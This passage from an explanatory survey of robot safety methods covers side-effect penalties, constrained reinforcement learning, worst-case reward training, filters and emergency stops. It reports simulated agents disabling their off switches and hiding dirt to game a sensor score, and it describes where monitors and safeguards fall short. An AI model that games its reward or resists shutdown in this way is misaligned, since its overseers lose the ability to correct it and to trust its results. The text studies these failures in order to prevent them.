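- λ sets the weight of caution. Turner and colleagues interpret it loosely as how much the designers doubt their reward.

Suppose a warehouse robot has two other rewards, one for stacking crates and one for reaching the loading bay. If it waits, its prospects are 10 under each reward, or 20 in total. Pushing through a row of crates earns 1 but cuts its stacking prospects to 4, so the penalty is 6 divided by 20, or 0.3. With λ at 0.67, the value used in the paper's main tests, pushing through is worth about 0.80. Steering round the crates earns only 0.9 but changes the robot's prospects by just 1 in total, so it is worth about 0.87. The robot therefore steers round the crates without a rule that specifically protects them.

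The penalty counts gains as well as losses to discourage the robot from disabling its off switch. If waiting would lead to a shutdown, disabling the switch increases the reward the robot can expect under nearly every reward function. A penalty on losses alone would not count that increase.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five small simulated grids. An agent with no penalty pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumped into a pacing person and disabled its off switch. The full method avoided all three, although its other rewards were random. It also passed two tests for perverse incentives. In one, some rival penalties led the agent to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward and then put the vase back to be destroyed. This happened because those penalties compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted.

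The successful agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its grid. A version that learned by trial and error and compared outcomes only one step ahead still disabled the switch, because most of the effect comes later. In a simple case with a discount factor γ of 0.996, comparing one step ahead gives a penalty of 1, while comparing with being shut down gives 250. A real robot has no perfect model, so it could easily underestimate delayed effects. The penalty weight λ is also hard to set, since the agent never finished its task when λ was above 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses this problem by adjusting λ during use, with formal guarantees on how often the agent breaks a limit.

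A more basic limitation is that the penalty covers only what the other rewards depend on. If those rewards concern only crates and loading bays, the robot receives no penalty for breaking someone's nose.

### Forbidding known tricks

*Constrained reinforcement learning* gives the training algorithm a reward to maximise and a separate cost to keep below a limit. Developers often approximate the limit by multiplying the cost by a fixed weight and subtracting the result from the reward.

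*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests constrained reinforcement learning on a simulated robot that can hide dirt under a rug. The grid has 25 squares, four of them dirty, and one bin. A cheap sensor counts the squares that look clean, so covering dirt raises the score as much as picking it up. The true objective counts only dirt that reaches the bin. The constrained cost is 1 each time the robot covers dirt, plus 1 if it finishes still holding dirt.

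A robot trained on the sensor alone reached a score of 23, covered dirt twice and put none in the bin. The constrained robot also scored 23, but it covered nothing and put two of the four units in the bin. Osei proves that in this grid

rise in sensor score = dirt put in the bin + cost

A hard cap on the cost would therefore give a guarantee. If the score rises by four and the cost is at most one, at least three units must have reached the bin. The experiment used the fixed weight instead of the cap, so it did not test this guarantee.

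Osei claims that the constrained robot abandoned no dirt, but its published cost of 1, when it covered nothing, means it finished with dirt it never delivered. For the other robot, the grid's score rose from 20 to 23, which implies that three squares changed, but Osei's check of the formula counts two.

The improvement depended on both the penalty and demonstrations of genuine cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. When an earlier version of the software overwrote the demonstrations, the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the unconstrained robot. Both robots trained and ran on a single layout. The penalty covers only two tricks that Osei had already identified, so a robot that learned to block the sensor would not be penalised.

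### Training for the worst reward that fits

Designers may not know how their proxy is wrong, but they may know roughly how well it tracks their real aims under a policy they already trust. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation, r, with the proxy under that trusted policy. They then train the robot to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If the real aim is one of these rewards, the new policy improves on the trusted one by at least

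r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

P is how far the new policy's average proxy reward exceeds the trusted policy's, in standard deviations. D measures how differently the two policies behave. If P is 1, D is 2 and r is 0.8, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the new policy is certainly better. If r is 0.6 instead, the guaranteed improvement is −0.2, so the new policy could be worse.

Worst-case training can discourage a trick that nobody listed. If a humanoid's trusted way of getting up never involves kicking, the correlation contains no information about kicks, so their true reward could be arbitrarily low. Training for the worst case therefore discourages kicking.

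Liu and colleagues tested the method in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, glucose control and tomato watering, and on a language model. Its worst-case reward was higher than that of an earlier method that also penalises departures from a trusted policy, and its true reward was competitive. However, they know of no principled way to choose r, so they tried several values for each task and settled on figures from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. If a designer sets r too high, the guarantee doesn't hold. The method also needs an acceptable policy to start from, and a neural network has to estimate how far the new policy departs from it. That estimate can be wrong in rare situations.

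Developers still need to find out whether a trained robot is gaming its reward. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built automatic detectors and checked them against experts' labels on 2,156 simulated training episodes. About 78% of the episodes they flagged were real cases of reward hacking, and they caught about 82% of all cases. However, the detector for specification gaming compares the proxy reward with the true objective. Researchers can define both in a simulator, but usually nobody can measure the true objective when a robot is working on a pavement.

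### A fall that counts the impact

The most direct way to make a humanoid get up from a fall less violently is to penalize impact in its reward. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, did this for Unitree's G1, the model that struck a man in the nose. They rewarded a simulated robot for reaching a few key poses from five recordings of people falling and getting up, and penalized it for forceful collisions, sudden changes in momentum and abrupt changes in force. They then combined the resulting movements into one policy, which chooses a suitable pose as the robot falls.

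In simulation, this policy hit the ground more softly than a robot that went limp, whose impacts exceeded 400 newtons. It is less clear how much the new penalties contributed, because peak force in the joints was 41.9 newtons without them and 41.0 with them, while individual results varied by roughly 20 newtons either way. On a real G1, the full policy got up in all ten attempts on a mat and in eight of ten on a slippery surface, compared with ten and seven for Unitree's own controller. Xu and colleagues counted only successful recoveries in these trials, so the results show that the policy works on a physical robot but not that it lands more softly.

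The penalties protect the robot more than the people around it. No bystanders were near the robot in the published tests, and the policy relies on sensors that measure the robot's own body, so it can't see anyone. The robot might hurt fewer people because it moves less violently, but Xu and colleagues did not measure that.

Their paper also describes Unitree's own recovery controller as a fixed sequence of joint positions. If the robot that caused the nose injury on stage was running that controller, no reward had trained it to kick, and Eren Chen's explanation of the injury was wrong. But Unitree may have changed the controller since, or the performers may have installed another.

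### Training scenes that separate two goals

If a robot learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, the remedy is to add training scenes where pursuing that goal earns a different score from pursuing the intended one. A small share of such scenes was enough in CoinRun, and a couple of extra demonstrations helped π0.5.

To find those scenes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues search for high regret, where the robot falls furthest short of the best possible score. Searching for low scores instead can fail. If nobody is at home, every medicine robot scores 0, so the search could keep selecting empty houses, where the robot can't learn to recognise the addressee. Regret in those houses is zero because no policy could do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training to raise the worst score can leave the wrong goal in place when little reward is available in some scenes, whatever the robot does.

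A language model may be able to suggest which feature to vary. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained a simulated mouse in mazes with the cheese in or near the top right corner. They gave GPT-4 Turbo recordings of the mouse and asked how the training might fail. In 80% of queries, the model identified the problem that the mouse could not tell the cheese from its location. The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places, used the model to judge which attempts were better, and trained a new reward on those judgments. They finished training the mouse in the original mazes with this reward.

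This improved its performance in unfamiliar mazes in seven settings and made no difference in three. It did not help when the cheese was confined to such a small area during training that the two goals were indistinguishable. The prompt was specifically about goal generalisation, and researchers had already published this maze as an example, so the task may have been easier for GPT-4 than it would be for a developer with a new robot.

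Testers can also look for a wrong goal after training by changing features that stayed constant during training. Suppose a robot's wrong goal shows in one delivery out of 100. The chance of never seeing it in 200 ordinary test deliveries is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A tester who sets up a scene that reveals the goal may see it on the first attempt. The tests that asked robot arms for an unusual object in a familiar scene worked this way. But the number of possible tests grows quickly. If 20 features stayed constant in training, there are 20 to change one at a time and 190 pairs to change together.

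Sinha and colleagues recommend *red-teaming*, in which testers look for inputs that make the robot fail, for example by altering what it sees. For scenes too dangerous to stage, they suggest using world models, which generate realistic predictions of what the robot would see and what its actions would cause. These models often predict poorly when a situation is missing from their training data, so they may get the same rare cases wrong as the robot.

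### Looking inside a robot model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal signals represent. They can use a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates a fact about the scene from those signals. They can also use *steering*, which means changing a signal and watching how the behaviour changes.

According to *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers have used probes on OpenVLA to read out spatial relations between objects and the targets of movements. They have also found signals in robot models that change how fast or how high the robot moves. Work on π0.5 sorts internal features by how general they are, which might help distinguish a general skill from a memorised one. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) lists similar work on Magma, another robot model, as well as attempts to find an internal model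 of the world.

None of this work reports detecting a wrong goal. A probe for movement targets might show that an arm is about to reach for its usual object instead of the requested one, and a monitor could then stop it. Finding out why the arm selected that object is harder. If the addressee is always the person nearest the door in the training scenes, a probe trained on them can't distinguish "addressee" from "person nearest the door". Researchers would need scenes where these are different people, which are the same scenes that would expose the goal through the robot's behaviour.

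### A filter between the policy and the motors

Engineers can also leave the goal alone and block dangerous movements. A runtime filter checks each command before it reaches the motors and replaces any that would be unsafe. Many such filters use a *control barrier function*, a formula h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a delivery robot, h could be its distance from the nearest person minus half a metre. The filter allows a movement only if

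dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the safety margin changes, and α is a positive constant. If α is 2 per second, a robot 1.5 metres from a person has a margin of 1 metre and may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At 0.75 metres, it may approach at only 0.5 metres per second, and at 0.5 metres it may not approach. The permitted speed shrinks with the margin, so the margin never becomes negative. If the policy outputs a faster approach, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted movement.

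The inequality doesn't refer to the robot's goal, so the filter prevents collisions whether the reward was badly written or the robot learned the wrong thing. Sinha and colleagues list barrier functions among the methods that give strong assurances of physical safety. The assurance depends on correct measurements and on motors that can carry out the correction. If a person runs at the robot, it may be unable to back away fast enough. A filter that uses the same faulty perception as the planner can fail along with it. The Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in Tempe, was a simpler, independent safeguard, and it prevented the crash in most of Volvo's simulations.

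Suppose a household robot serves peanuts to a guest who is allergic to them. It approaches slowly, keeps half a metre away and puts the bowl down gently. The margin stays positive throughout, so the filter never intervenes. The danger depends on what is in the bowl, who will eat it and how they will react, none of which can be determined from distances and speeds.

An engineer could write a second barrier that keeps peanuts two metres from this guest, and the filter would enforce it. But the robot would first have to know about the allergy and recognise peanuts, even in a sauce. Without similar knowledge, the medicine robot can move safely and still hand heart tablets to a neighbour.

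Sinha and colleagues describe newer guardrails that predict hazards with a learned model or have a language model check proposed actions. These could catch the peanut hazard, but they need to understand as many tasks as the robot they protect. An uncertain robot could instead ask a person, but this does little when the robot confidently pursues a wrong goal. The medicine robot would not ask, because it is certain who is nearest the door.

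### Force limits and emergency stops

Limiting a robot's force or speed makes a collision less harmful. A 3-kilogram arm moving at 2 metres per second carries 6 joules of energy, but less than 0.4 at half a metre per second. Sinha and colleagues also recommend soft materials, which reduce injuries when control fails, and sensors over the whole body that detect contact. Padding also has the advantage that no prompt or software fault can remove it.

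Limiting motor force doesn't reduce the damage a humanoid's weight can do when it falls. A limit low enough to be safe may also leave the robot too weak to lift a box or push open a heavy gate. Some harmful acts need very little force, such as spreading ammonia over bleach, which releases toxic gas.

An emergency stop protects people from unforeseen goals if someone notices the danger and can reach the button. It should cut power through a circuit separate from the planning software, so that a robot with a reason to avoid shutdown, as in the off-switch game, can't override it. Stopping must also leave the robot in a safe state. Xu and colleagues found that a simulated G1 landed hardest when its motors had no torque, so a humanoid probably needs to sit or lie down in a controlled way before the power goes off. A stop can also leave a robot on a level crossing, or thousands of robots in the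 road at once.

### Releasing robots in stages

Companies can start with a few robots in an easy area, with people watching, and add more as the evidence improves. This is a good way to find frequent problems, such as robots blocking dropped kerbs, if somebody looks for them, but it is poor at finding rare ones. In the worst case Cruise estimated, the flaw in how its cars pulled over would cause a dangerous collision once every 10 million miles. At that rate, 50 cars each driving 100 miles a day would have only about a one-in-six chance of such a collision in a year.

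Software updates need to be released in stages too. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the flaw that made its cars drive past school buses. If it had first given the update to 1% of its cars for the same length of time, it could have expected about 0.12 citations and would probably have seen none. The trial would have protected people near the other 99% of cars while it lasted, but Waymo might then have released the update to all of them. Deliberate tests with school buses would have been a better way to find the flaw. Staged updates also prevent one faulty release from stopping every robot on the same day.

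### Causes and safeguards

Physical safeguards work whatever caused the robot's behaviour, as long as the harm comes from a collision or too much force. People have much less protection from a robot that does the wrong thing gently and skilfully.

| Cause | Prevention | Detection | Containment | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly written objective | Inverse reward design, side-effect penalties, constraints, worst-case training | Comparing the score with the real aim | Movement filters and force limits | Most tests are simulations, and the real aim is hard to measure |
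| Condition left out of an instruction | Robot constitutions and questions to the user | A second model that checks each step | Little, if the movement itself is gentle | Facts that nobody has told the robot |
| Wrongly learned goal | Training scenes that separate the rival goals | Tests that break links present in training | Filters, for collisions only | Links that nobody thought to break, and no proven internal test |
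| Resistance to being stopped | Uncertainty about the objective, and penalties that count gains | Shutdown tests | A stop circuit outside the planning software | Few tests on robots, and some robots are dangerous when they stop |
| Perception error | Better sensors and training data | Tests in known difficult scenes | A filter with its own sensors | A filter that shares the error |
| One flaw in many copies | Different software in parts of the fleet | Staged release and deliberate tests | Suspending the service | Rare triggers, and cities with no alternative transport |
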